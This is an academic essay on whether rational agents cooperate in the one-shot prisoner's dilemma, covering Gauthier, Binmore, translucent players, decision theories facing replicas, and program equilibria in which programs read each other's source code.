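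The charge of changing the game does not apply to this reply, because the players neither choose nor reveal a disposition and the payoff table stays the same. Gauthier's claim is about the prisoner's dilemma itself and does not rely on the bridge principle.

This means he can no longer argue with the Foole on the Foole's own terms. His later theory comes close to the answer he rejected in 1983, that selfish people all do worse than they might. Ada can agree that she and Ben would both gain if both aimed at mutual benefit, and still point out that she would gain more by defecting. Unless she already accepts mutual benefit as her standard, the theory gives her no reason to cooperate.

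Hurley welcomes the change. He describes the later Gauthier as holding that a person's own benefit is only one of many sources of reasons, so having made a promise can itself be a reason to keep it. This seems closer to how people actually keep promises, and it is far from deriving morality from self-interest.

### The game of Chicken

The standard of mutual benefit gives less clear advice in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives a version of it:

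| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ada drives on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben drives on, Ada now does better to swerve, since 1 is better than a crash. There are two equilibria without randomizing, and in each, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. Both are already Pareto-optimal. Mutual swerving, which looks like the cooperative outcome, is not better for both players than either equilibrium, because the driver who didn't swerve would fall from 3 to 2. A rule for improving on best replies therefore yields no improvement here, and it doesn't settle whether Ada should be the one to swerve.

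In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time and averages 1.5. Both do better than that if they both swerve. So what counts as rational by Gauthier's standard depends on which equilibrium he starts from. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

He could appeal to fairness, which he also required of agreements. But if the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average, the same as when both swerve, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. Best replies in this game can therefore be both fair and optimal. Chicken shows that optimality alone cannot replace best replies in general, though it does not refute the claim that rational people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

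Chicken is also awkward for the older theory. If Ada can show Ben that she will never swerve, and he has not committed himself, he will swerve and she will get 3, so the disposition is a good one to adopt. If Ben has adopted the same disposition for the same reason, they both drive on and crash, and version A of the bridge principle implies that both are acting rationally. Version B would permit them to swerve, since by then each knows that the disposition was a mistake.

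### Sugden's reading: choosing together

Sugden suggests that constrained maximizers ask a different question from ordinary players. He begins with two footballers on the same team, one choosing whether to pass left or right and the other choosing which way to run. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring, and if both go right, 11%. If they go different ways, they have no chance. Obviously they should both go right. Yet each does best by going left if he expects the other to go left, so best replies alone don't determine which way they should go. A coach who tells them both to go right is answering "What should we do?", while a player who asks why *he* should go right is asking what to do given a guess about his teammate.

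Gauthier's definition of cooperation has the same form. A person cooperates only if she bases her act on a joint strategy, which specifies an act for each player. If the players cannot talk, the joint strategy is the one they would have agreed on if they could have made binding contracts. In Sugden's own theory of team reasoning, the players pursue a shared goal, whereas Gauthier's players each want the best for themselves and settle on a joint strategy through an imagined bargain. Sugden therefore treats constrained maximization as a contractarian relative of team reasoning.

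On this reading, Ada considers the four combinations of actions she and Ben could take, sees that they would agree on mutual cooperation, and cooperates if she is assured that he will too. She doesn't need to choose a disposition first. Gauthier called the choice among dispositions "a heuristic device", meaning that it was a way of expressing what rationality requires rather than a choice anyone actually makes. If so, the extra move on which the different-game objection depends doesn't exist. Ada and Ben have the same options and payoffs as in the original table and only reason about them differently.

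Ada's situation differs from the footballers' in an important way, though. A footballer who expects his teammate to go right does best individually by going right too, whereas Ada does best individually by defecting even when she is sure that Ben will cooperate. Joint reasoning gives the footballers an expectation they lacked, but it has to give Ada a reason to pass up a better reply.

Sugden defends constrained maximization on practical grounds. As he reads Gauthier, the advice to be a constrained maximizer is good in the world as it is, gets better as more people follow it, and benefits everyone if everyone follows it. But it is good advice for a single person only if others can read her fairly well and enough of them are constrained maximizers themselves. Sugden notices some tension here, since Gauthier mixes a theory about perfect reasoners with guesses about real people. This matters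 for the dispute with Binmore. Joint reasoning does not require a disposition game, but the argument that Ada benefits from reasoning that way depends on Ben seeing her disposition, which is not part of the original payoff table.

### How much of the different-game objection survives

If the bridge principle is true, only the last step of the objection fails. The equilibrium of the disposition game would then be evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because it would make Ada's later act rational when she faces the original options and payoffs. The exception would cover only people who are free to defect and have shown each other dispositions worth having. It would not cover a prisoner who knows nothing about the person in the next cell, since even a constrained maximizer defects when she has no grounds for expecting cooperation.

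If the principle is false, the whole objection to the argument of *Morals by agreement* stands. Gauthier would still have some good advice about what sort of person to become, which Parfit and MacIntosh accept and Binmore need not reject, but he would have no argument that cooperating is rational for someone whose payoffs are still those of the dilemma.

The case for rejecting it seems stronger. Versions A and B can require a person to die over a coconut, C no longer supports Ada's cooperation, and a selfish person would see no reason for the narrower version that handles all the examples. That leaves Gauthier's 2015 claim that people should judge their choices by mutual benefit from the start. Binmore cannot answer this claim by saying that the game has changed, but transparency does little to support it either, because seeing Ben's disposition at most assures Ada that he will cooperate,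 without giving her a reason to cooperate herself.

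## The view that the game stays the same and the players' expectations change

If Ada thinks Ben will cooperate whatever she does, knowing that he will cooperate gives her no reason to do the same. But she may think that if she decided to defect instead, he would sense it and defect too. She then has a selfish reason to cooperate, even though the game's moves and payoffs are unchanged. On this view, transparency changes how each player expects the other's choice to depend on their own.

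Suppose both plan to cooperate. If Ada switched to defecting, Ben would notice with probability *p*, in time to defect as well. Switching would bring her 3 if he missed it and 1 if he noticed, which averages 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating brings her 2, so it is at least as good once *p* reaches one half. The dominance argument compares Ada's payoffs while holding Ben's act fixed, but she believes his act may change with hers.

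### Halpern and Pass's translucent players

The computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2013) built a general theory around beliefs of this kind in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. They call players opaque if a change in one player's strategy doesn't affect what the others do, and translucent if a player may believe that it does. Gauthier used "translucent" for people whose lasting dispositions others can partly read, whereas Halpern and Pass apply it to changes of strategy.

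In Halpern and Pass's opening example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain and being sued costs much more, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and word may leak out. If a firm expects its rival to sue on hearing of the plan, it does better to hold back when the chance of a leak, multiplied by the cost of being sued, exceeds the gain from suing. If being sued costs a hundred times what suing gains, any chance of a leak above 1% is enough to make holding back the better choice. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

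In the formal model, a state of the world specifies what every player does and believes. A function takes a state, a player and a strategy she is not using, and returns the state that would result if she switched to that strategy and everyone else finished reacting. A player is rational if, given her beliefs, no switch would raise her expected payoff. Suppose Ada and Ben both cooperate. If Ben would defect too once Ada switched to defecting, the switch would lower her payoff from 2 to 1, so she keeps cooperating. If he would still cooperate, the switch would raise her payoff from 2 to 3, so she defects.

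Standard game theory is the special case in which a player's switch to another strategy never changes anyone else's strategy or beliefs. Halpern and Pass prove that, in this case, the model allows rational players exactly the same strategies as standard theory does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such strategy is to defect.

Without that restriction, far fewer strategies are irrational. Even if everyone is rational, believes that the others would stay rational after a switch, and so on, a player can rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. She repeats the test as strategies are ruled out. Cooperating passes this test in every prisoner's dilemma, because its best payoff, from mutual cooperation (here 2), is higher than the worst payoff from defecting, from mutual defection (here 1). Defecting passes too. The corresponding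 notion of equilibrium also requires each player to get at least what she could guarantee herself, which here is 1, so the only equilibria are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### Should the leaks be part of the game?

Someone who thinks transparency creates a different game would want to put the leaks into the game tree. Halpern and Pass considered doing so and called it a more direct approach. In the larger game, a player's plan might leak, the other player could change plans in response, that change might leak too, and so on. A theorist would have to specify how likely each leak was, what players concluded from hearing nothing, and what it meant to intend an act one might still revise. Strategies would be infinitely long, because leaks and responses could continue without limit. Halpern and Pass could keep to the original, finite game by reasoning directly about what would happen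 if a player switched.

This is a good reason for choosing a model, but it doesn't show that the firms are in the smaller game. The short version also leaves out what happens if the leaks stop at a known moment. Both players can then revise their plans unnoticed, and defecting dominates again. Hume's second farmer was in the same position, because nobody could react to what he did.

The larger game can avoid this if the end is unpredictable. Suppose the players' current plans become final at a moment that neither can foresee. Each plans to cooperate until noticing that the other plans to defect, and then plans to defect too. Let *p* be each player's chance of noticing a switch by the other and reacting before the plans become final. If *p* is at least one half, neither gains by switching. So the players can cooperate in an ordinary game, with independent strategies, for the reason Halpern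 and Pass describe. This game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma more than a one-shot one, although the players collect their payoffs only once.

### Translucency in the laboratory

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the same idea to explain why people cooperate in one-shot experiments. They also let Ada be unsure whether Ben plans to cooperate. Cooperating is then rational for her if the chance that he would notice a switch, multiplied by the chance that he would otherwise cooperate, is at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. With the payoffs used here, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, so the product must be at least one half. Chances of 80% and 70% are enough, since their product is 56%, but two chances of 70% give only 49%.

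A higher reward for mutual cooperation makes cooperating easier to justify. If Ada is sure that Ben plans to cooperate, the chance of his noticing a plan to defect must be at least one half to justify her cooperating when the reward is 2, but only one quarter when it is 2.5. This could explain the rise in cooperation that Charness and his colleagues observed, but so could concern for other people. Capraro and Halpern also account for patterns in other games, such as people contributing more to a common pool when the group is larger, and competing firms being less likely to keep their prices high when there are more of them. They say that most rival explanations fail to predict all the patterns they consider.

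However, participants in such experiments usually play anonymously through computers, where nobody can see them look guilty. Capraro and Halpern concede that the belief is arguably inappropriate there. They think people acquire it in everyday life, where others do notice signs of guilt, and bring it into the laboratory. Ada's calculation depends only on what she believes Ben would do. A participant who cooperates for this reason may therefore be reasoning correctly from a false belief, and she would lose her reason to cooperate if she learned the truth. Binmore's evidence that cooperation in these games fades with experience fits this account as well as it fits his own.

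### Is it irrational to believe that the other will do as you do?

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno considers a player with the payoffs used here who believes that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bonanno's basic definition counts a choice as rational if it is the best one given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. By that definition she acts rationally, as did people who sold their homes because they expected the Rapture in May 2011. Anyone who calls her irrational has to find fault with her belief.

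The usual objection is that the belief violates an independence condition. The condition requires Ada's beliefs about what Ben may do to stay the same when she supposes that she acts differently from how she has chosen. Bonanno quotes the philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who treat independent choice as part of what a table of strategies means. Most game theorists build the condition into their definition of rationality without stating it, by holding a player's beliefs about the others constant while they compare her options.

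A real connection between the players' acts doesn't help Ada if she doesn't know about it. In one of Bonanno's examples, the other player is a computer that will receive her choice and copy it. She would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if she believes that the other player will defect whatever she does, defecting is rational. She is like someone who needs hot water and turns the tap marked "hot", not knowing that the labels are swapped.

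Bonanno concludes that a belief in matching choices may be far-fetched without being irrational. He notes that game theorists readily accept such beliefs about other people. In an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, one player thinks that two others will act alike because they may have gone to the same business school, although neither influences the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn extends this kind of belief to a player's own act. In what he calls a dependency equilibrium, the players may regard their acts as having a common cause. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium.

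I think the comparison with the third player leaves out the difficulty in Ada's case. The third player controls neither act, so the connection between them is only information for him. Ada controls one of the acts, and she could accept that her choice and Ben's will probably match and still wonder whether that is a reason to cooperate, since her choice can't affect his.

### The replica in the next cell

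Suppose Ben is an atom-for-atom copy of Ada in an identical cell. No signal passes between them, so neither would notice if the other changed their mind. Yet Ada can be almost certain that they will make the same choice.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. In that puzzle, a person gets whatever is in a closed box and can also take a visible thousand dollars. The box contains a million if a predictor expected her to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other leaves their thousand. Lewis treats the other prisoner's choice as the prediction, since one way to predict what somebody will do is to see what a copy of them does in the same situation.

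Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how well things are likely to go given that one performs it. Ada's cooperating is evidence that her replica cooperates, so she expects about 2 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting. They therefore advise her to cooperate.

The resemblance doesn't have to be close. With Lewis's sums of money, the evidential argument favours cooperating if Ada thinks that she and Ben are more than 50.05% likely to choose alike. With the payoffs used here, the figure is 75%. At exactly 75%, she expects 1.5 from either act, and she gives Ben a 75% chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 25% chance if she defects. The difference of one half is the same threshold as when Ben could notice her switch. The calculation is the same, but here her act is only evidence of what he does, whereas in the earlier case it caused him to change.

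Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, so they consider this difference decisive. Lewis, one of them, thought it rational to defect no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are of deciding alike. Whether Ben cooperates doesn't depend on what Ada does now, and either way she gets 1 more by defecting.

An evidential theorist can point out that people who follow this advice against their replicas get 1 each, while those who reject it get 2. The causal theorist answers that the second group had better partners, and that each of them would have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting. But nobody with a perfect replica ever gets 3, because if they defect, the replica does too. Causal theorists have to say that Ada should compare her payoff with one she is certain not to get.

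Functional decision theorists, among them the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hold instead that Ada is choosing the result of a decision procedure that her replica also uses, so she should compare the outcome if both cooperate with the outcome if both defect. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online introduction for readers who learned traditional game theory, applies such non-causal theories to the game.

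Evidential and functional theorists can still disagree with each other. Suppose the police may have given both prisoners a drug that makes people likelier to cooperate without affecting how they reason. If Ada cooperates, that is evidence that both had the drug, and so that Ben will cooperate. An evidential theorist counts this in favour of cooperating, unless Ada can already tell whether she has had the drug. A functional theorist ignores it, because nothing about Ben's reasoning follows from hers. If the connection is strong enough in each case, the advice is as follows:

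| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben would notice Ada's switch and react** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Ben is Ada's replica in a separate cell** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **A hidden drug may have affected both** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

These theorists all accept dominance reasoning when Ben's act is independent of Ada's, but they disagree about what independence means. It could mean that her act doesn't cause his, that it is no evidence about his, or that it determines nothing about Ben's reasoning.

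### The fallacy of the twins

One argument for cooperating relies on rationality alone, without replicas. Two rational people with the same problem must reach the same answer, so Ada and Ben will either both cooperate or both defect. Since they both prefer mutual cooperation, they should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. As *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) describes it, superrational players in a symmetric game consider only the outcomes in which they act alike, and choose the best. They would also both swerve in the game of Chicken.

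Binmore calls this argument the fallacy of the twins. If there is only one rational answer, two rational players will both reach it, but Ada can't choose which answer it is. Suppose the rational answer is to defect. Then a rational Ben defects, and if Ada cooperates, she makes a mistake that he has no reason to repeat. To find out which answer is rational, she has to consider all four outcomes, including the two in which they act differently. She can't start by assuming that they will act alike, because that is a conclusion of the analysis. The argument resembles the question Binmore's mother asked about everybody behaving like him.

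This seems to me a good answer to Hofstadter, but perfect replicas would also make the same mistakes. The orthodox response to replicas is that players who are bound to choose alike aren't choosing independently. They face a single decision with two possible results, 2 each or 1 each. Cooperating is plainly right, but the decision isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The objection to Gauthier has the same form, except that it concerns visible dispositions rather than built-in likeness.

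Binmore's method of reading payoffs off hypothetical choices, which he also uses in *Game Theory* (2007), assumes independence too. Ada would defect if she knew Ben's act, whichever it was. This seems to imply that she should defect when she doesn't know it, but evidential theorists can deny that when her own choice is evidence of his.

### Bermúdez's argument

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that Lewis's comparison removes what makes the prisoner's dilemma a dilemma. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has to take all four outcomes seriously. If Ada is highly confident that Ben will choose as she does, she regards the two outcomes in which only one of them defects as practically impossible. She therefore can't believe she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez later added that the prisoner's dilemma requires two people to make a choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem only one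 person really does, since the predictor's act follows from what that person does.

The first argument works, at most, for players who are nearly certain to choose alike, but Lewis required a much lower probability. If Ada and Ben are 80% likely to choose alike, evidential and causal theorists already give opposite advice, and Ada still has to allow for a 20% chance that they will choose differently.

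Even near certainty may not be enough to change the game. In the standard analysis, Ada knows that she and Ben are both rational, works out that both will defect, and is then certain that none of the other three outcomes will happen. Nobody concludes that she is therefore playing a different game. Bermúdez could answer that she rules out those outcomes by reasoning about the game, whereas if Ben were her replica, she could rule out two of them before she started. But in both cases Ada can still choose either action. Bonanno draws the distinction that causal theorists need here, between outcomes that a player is sure won't happen and outcomes that her choice couldn't bring about.

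Bermúdez's second argument applies best to a predictor who simply reads off what Ada will do. But her replica is a second chooser, however closely his choices match hers, because he deliberates as she does, has his own preferences and faces the same problem about her.

### Which disagreements affect what Ada should do

How likely Ben is to notice a switch is a question of fact. The chance may be considerable if he and Ada sit across a table, and it is zero if they are in separate cells. If both sides agree on the chance and on what Ben would do if he noticed, they will give Ada the same advice.

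They may still disagree about what to include in the description of the game. Binmore can say that she cooperates in a larger game with leaks and responses, while Halpern and Pass can say that she cooperates in the original game because of what she believes about Ben. She does the same thing for the same reason in both descriptions. But the choice of description affects whether we can say that rational people sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Halpern and Pass can say so because they don't treat independence as part of the game. Their result doesn't refute the dominance argument, which was always about players whose choices are independent.

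MacIntosh's definition of the prisoner's dilemma requires the choices to be logically as well as causally independent, which arguably excludes perfect replicas. Lewis requires only causal independence, so his definition can include them. Whichever definition Ada accepts, she still has two options and needs a decision theory to choose between them.

The same is true of Gauthier's Ada when she has to decide whether to honour Ben's trust. He has already read her disposition and made his choice. If she doesn't yet know what he chose, she faces a form of Newcomb's problem, because his reading of her is a prediction. If he reads people perfectly, her defecting would show that he had recognised her as a defector and defected himself. An evidential theorist therefore tells her to cooperate, without needing Gauthier's bridge principle, while a causal theorist tells her to defect.

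If she then learns that Ben has cooperated, her act is no longer evidence about his, so the evidential theorist also tells her to defect. The functional theorist still advises her to cooperate, because Ben chose by working out what she would do in exactly this position. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates even when she knows her partner has already cooperated, so the functional theory is the only one of the three that supports her throughout.

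## Programs that read each other's source code

Gauthier left open what makes people's dispositions visible and what makes people act on them. Both are easy to specify for computer programs. One program can read another's source code, and a computer runs the code as written.

Suppose Ada and Ben each write and submit a program without having seen the other's. A computer gives each program the other's text. Each program then returns "cooperate" or "defect", and Ada and Ben get the payoffs in the original table. This is a program game. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of "the game where the players choose programs", which means that neither Ada nor Ben can raise their own expected payoff by submitting a different program.

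Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that act for people on the internet, such as those that place bids for eBay users. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let others use their disk space. He took the central idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who pointed out in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

A programming language also determines which rules are available, so the program game avoids having to list every possible response to every rule. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it stops and returns an act.

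This is otherwise an ordinary game. Ada's choice of program doesn't influence Ben's choice, just as one prisoner's act doesn't influence the other's. But her choice can influence what his program does, because his program reads hers.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Ben submits a program that always defects, nothing Ada writes can change its output, so she gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any base-game equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is also a program equilibrium, since each player can submit a program that ignores its input and performs the equilibrium act. They also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

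### Cooperating only with a copy

Researchers studied such games before Tennenholtz named them. J. V. Howard credits Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a whole program as a single number, so anyone who reads it knows the program.

Howard's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It can't simply contain a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard instead wrote a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the other text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Just before his paper went to press, Howard discovered that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result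 in an unpublished 1984 article.

Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy-recognizer gets 1 from each of the five defectors and 2 from each of its four copies, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz proves that two copy-recognizers are in equilibrium. If Ben submits one, Ada gets 2 by submitting the same text. If she submits any other text, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1.

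He also shows that comparing texts can support any pair of average payoffs that the players' acts can produce, as long as neither player gets less than the worst the other could force on them. The lopsided bargain from Wärneryd's game of visible classes, in which Ada averages 2.4 and Ben 1.2, is therefore still possible when the rules are exact. Under the agreed text, Ada cooperates 60% of the time and Ben always does, but each defects if the other's text is different. If Ben changed his program, Ada would defect and he would get at most 1.

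Copy-recognition works only when the two programs are exactly the same. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that it fails if even a comment is changed, though comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what the program does. An extra space also defeats it. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives another example. If Ada writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and Ben writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate", both programs defect.

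Ada and Ben could avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand. They could also look for a password instead of a full copy, but then a defector could include the password. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched each other for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

Howard considered the objection that two players with the same program are one individual and so never play a proper prisoner's dilemma. He answered that the programs could compare only the subroutine they use for this game and differ in everything else. One could even write two programs that recognize each other but not themselves. The objection is weak in the program game anyway, because the players are Ada and Ben, who remain two people with separate choices even if they submit the same text.

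### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would cooperate with any program that is going to cooperate with it, however that program is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. They credit the idea to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev.

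The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Since a number can encode a program, a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement about numbers.

A proof-seeker clearly defects against an unconditional defector, but it is less obvious what two proof-seekers do against each other. Each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that it will find a proof, and so on without end. If so, both searches fail and both programs defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty what two proof-seekers would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted defection.

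In fact, both programs cooperate. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Then there is a proof that Ada's program cooperates and a proof that Ben's does. Each program finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so *P* is true. All of this follows from reading the two source codes, so the axioms can prove the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
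2. Now construct a sentence *L* that reads: "If this sentence has a proof, then *P* is true." Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
3. Suppose *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the axioms can also prove that *L* has one. Combining that with *L* itself gives a proof of *P*. By step 1, *P* is then true.
4. Step 3 has established that if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true. But this is exactly what *L* states, so the reasoning so far is a proof of *L*.
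5. Since *L* has a proof, step 3 gives a proof of *P*. The two programs find it, and both cooperate.

Steps 2 to 5 don't depend on what *P* is about. They prove Löb's theorem: if the axioms can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", they can prove *P*. The regress never starts because *L* refers to itself directly, and no step requires running one program inside the other.

Two proof-seekers playing each other are also in equilibrium. A program could get 3 against a proof-seeker only by defecting when the proof-seeker had proved it would cooperate. That can't happen if the axioms prove only true statements. So no program can get more than 2 against a proof-seeker, and another proof-seeker gets 2.

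Gauthier had to assume that two constrained maximizers would each expect the other to cooperate. Proof-seekers can prove that the other will cooperate, but whether they can depends on how their rule is worded. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the rule seems to give the other program the benefit of the doubt. The proof uses the same five steps, with *P* now the statement that both programs defect. Filan compares the result to a self-fulfilling prophecy and advises setting up the prophecy that leads to cooperation.

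A program that searched through all possible proofs might never stop. Critch therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length. Two proof-seekers cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Trying every string of characters in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that the search order makes no difference to the theorem. If the right proof comes first, the programs finish in a fraction of a second.

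Proof-seekers can cooperate across different programming languages, and even when they use somewhat different axioms. But they don't cooperate with every program that would cooperate with them. If Ben's code is too tangled for anyone to prove much about, Ada's proof-seeker defects even if his program would have cooperated. A related problem, which Oesterheld raised with Filan, is that it isn't clear which programs one can prove things about in practice.

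Barasz and colleagues instead complain that a proof-seeker also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, and so passes up a payoff of 3. They argue that people don't usually hesitate to exploit such a partner. Their example is a cold virus, which could mutate and make its host much sicker but almost certainly won't. The virus therefore acts as an unconditional cooperator, yet people feel no obligation to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. So they design a second program, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with its own kind and with proof-seekers but, like Danielson's harsher rule, exploits unconditional cooperators.

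### Simulating the other program

Ada's program could run Ben's and copy its move instead of proving anything about it. But if Ben's program does the same, neither ever stops. Howard suggested giving one program a faster computer, so that it always has time to work out what the slower program will do and copy it. Whoever writes the slower program then does best by making it cooperate. Both players get 2, but their positions differ, as they did with Nigel Howard's levels.

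Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to keep the players on the same footing. With some small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If Ada and Ben both submit this program, Ada's will usually simulate Ben's, which will usually simulate Ada's, and so on, but each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. With ε at 0.1, a chain takes ten runs on average. The chain always ends in cooperation, which every earlier run copies, so both players cooperate.

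Oesterheld likens this simulating program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The program simulates the earlier rounds instead of playing them, so it works even for players who meet only once.

Suppose Ada submits a program that always defects, and Ben submits the simulator. With probability ε, his program cooperates and she gets 3. Otherwise, it simulates her program and defects in response, and she gets 1. Her expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating. Oesterheld's later work uses payoffs of 4 for defecting alone and 3 for mutual cooperation, which raises the limit on ε to two thirds.

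Ada cannot do better by mixing. If her program cooperates against Ben's with probability *c*, she expects 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*, which is highest when *c* is 1. Her program also cannot cooperate only while Ben's is simulating it, because it receives the same input in the simulation as in the actual game. Binmore's answer to his mother does not apply here, because raising *c* raises the chance that Ben's program cooperates by 1 − ε times as much, and cooperating is better for her whenever that multiple is above one half.

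The simulator does slightly worse than a proof-seeker against defectors, getting 1 − ε instead of 1. A lower ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer. With three players, the simulations can also multiply. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

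Ada and Ben may not have consulted each other, so one may submit a proof-seeker and the other a simulator. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that these programs cooperate. Suppose there is a proof that the simulator cooperates. The proof-seeker finds it and cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, because it either cooperates without looking or copies the proof-seeker's cooperation. So if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

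With ε at 0.1, and Ada's payoff first, the programs do as follows against one another:

| | Ben: copy-recognizer | Ben: proof-seeker | Ben: simulator | Ben: always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada: copy-recognizer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |
| **Ada: proof-seeker** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ada: simulator** | 0.9, 1.2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| **Ada: always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

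The five cells with 2, 2 and the mutual defection in the bottom right corner are all equilibria, even when Ada and Ben can submit programs outside the table. But Ada has little reason to submit an unconditional defector, because switching to a proof-seeker wouldn't lower her payoff against any of the four programs in the table. It would lower her payoff by 1 against an unconditional cooperator, because a proof-seeker would cooperate instead of exploiting it.

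### Code as a commitment

Binmore complained that Gauthier gave people the power to bind themselves without explaining where it came from. In the program game, that power comes from the computer, which runs the same code that the other program has read. Ada can't edit her program afterwards, or show Ben's program one text and run another.

This is a good answer to Binmore but no help to Gauthier, who wanted a constraint that people impose on themselves. Someone has to own the computer and run it honestly, and Ada and Ben have to trust that person, who is the referee Taylor thought Nigel Howard's theory would need. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, the computer does not change the payoffs, but it takes away Ada's chance to change her mind.

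Even running the code may not be enough. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the acts that the programs select. If Ada's program prints "cooperate" but she can still refuse to share her disk space, she has the same incentive to defect as before, since Ben's cooperation is assured and refusing would give her a payoff of 3.

Critch and colleagues think that institutions might be able to cooperate without an enforcer. Suppose two companies each have internal policies and a culture that lead them to cooperate once they know the other will. They inspect each other thoroughly and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular in the way that Löb's theorem permits, and it comes true because both companies believe it. The statement is not a contract and would "add no mechanism of enforcement".

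I think this shifts enforcement to the companies' policies. The statement works only if those policies still hold when each board learns that the other company will cooperate. If a board can overrule its policy then, it faces the original payoffs and has the usual reason to defect. A company's culture and staff may change too slowly for the board to do this, and that slowness would then bind the company to its policy.

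### Do these theorists concede the objection?

Researchers who study programs that read each other's source code agree with Binmore's side about the structure of the game, in almost the same words. Tennenholtz uses "players" and "programmers" interchangeably. Critch and colleagues describe a "higher-level game" that the designers of the programs play. Barasz and colleagues write of an "expanded game" and Critch of a "meta-game", while Oesterheld describes the cooperation as occurring in an equilibrium of "this alternative game". In Duclaux and colleagues' definition, the available programs include the original acts, since a player can submit a program that ignores its input. The original game is thus a small part of the larger one, and they state that no equilibrium of the original game supports mutual cooperation.

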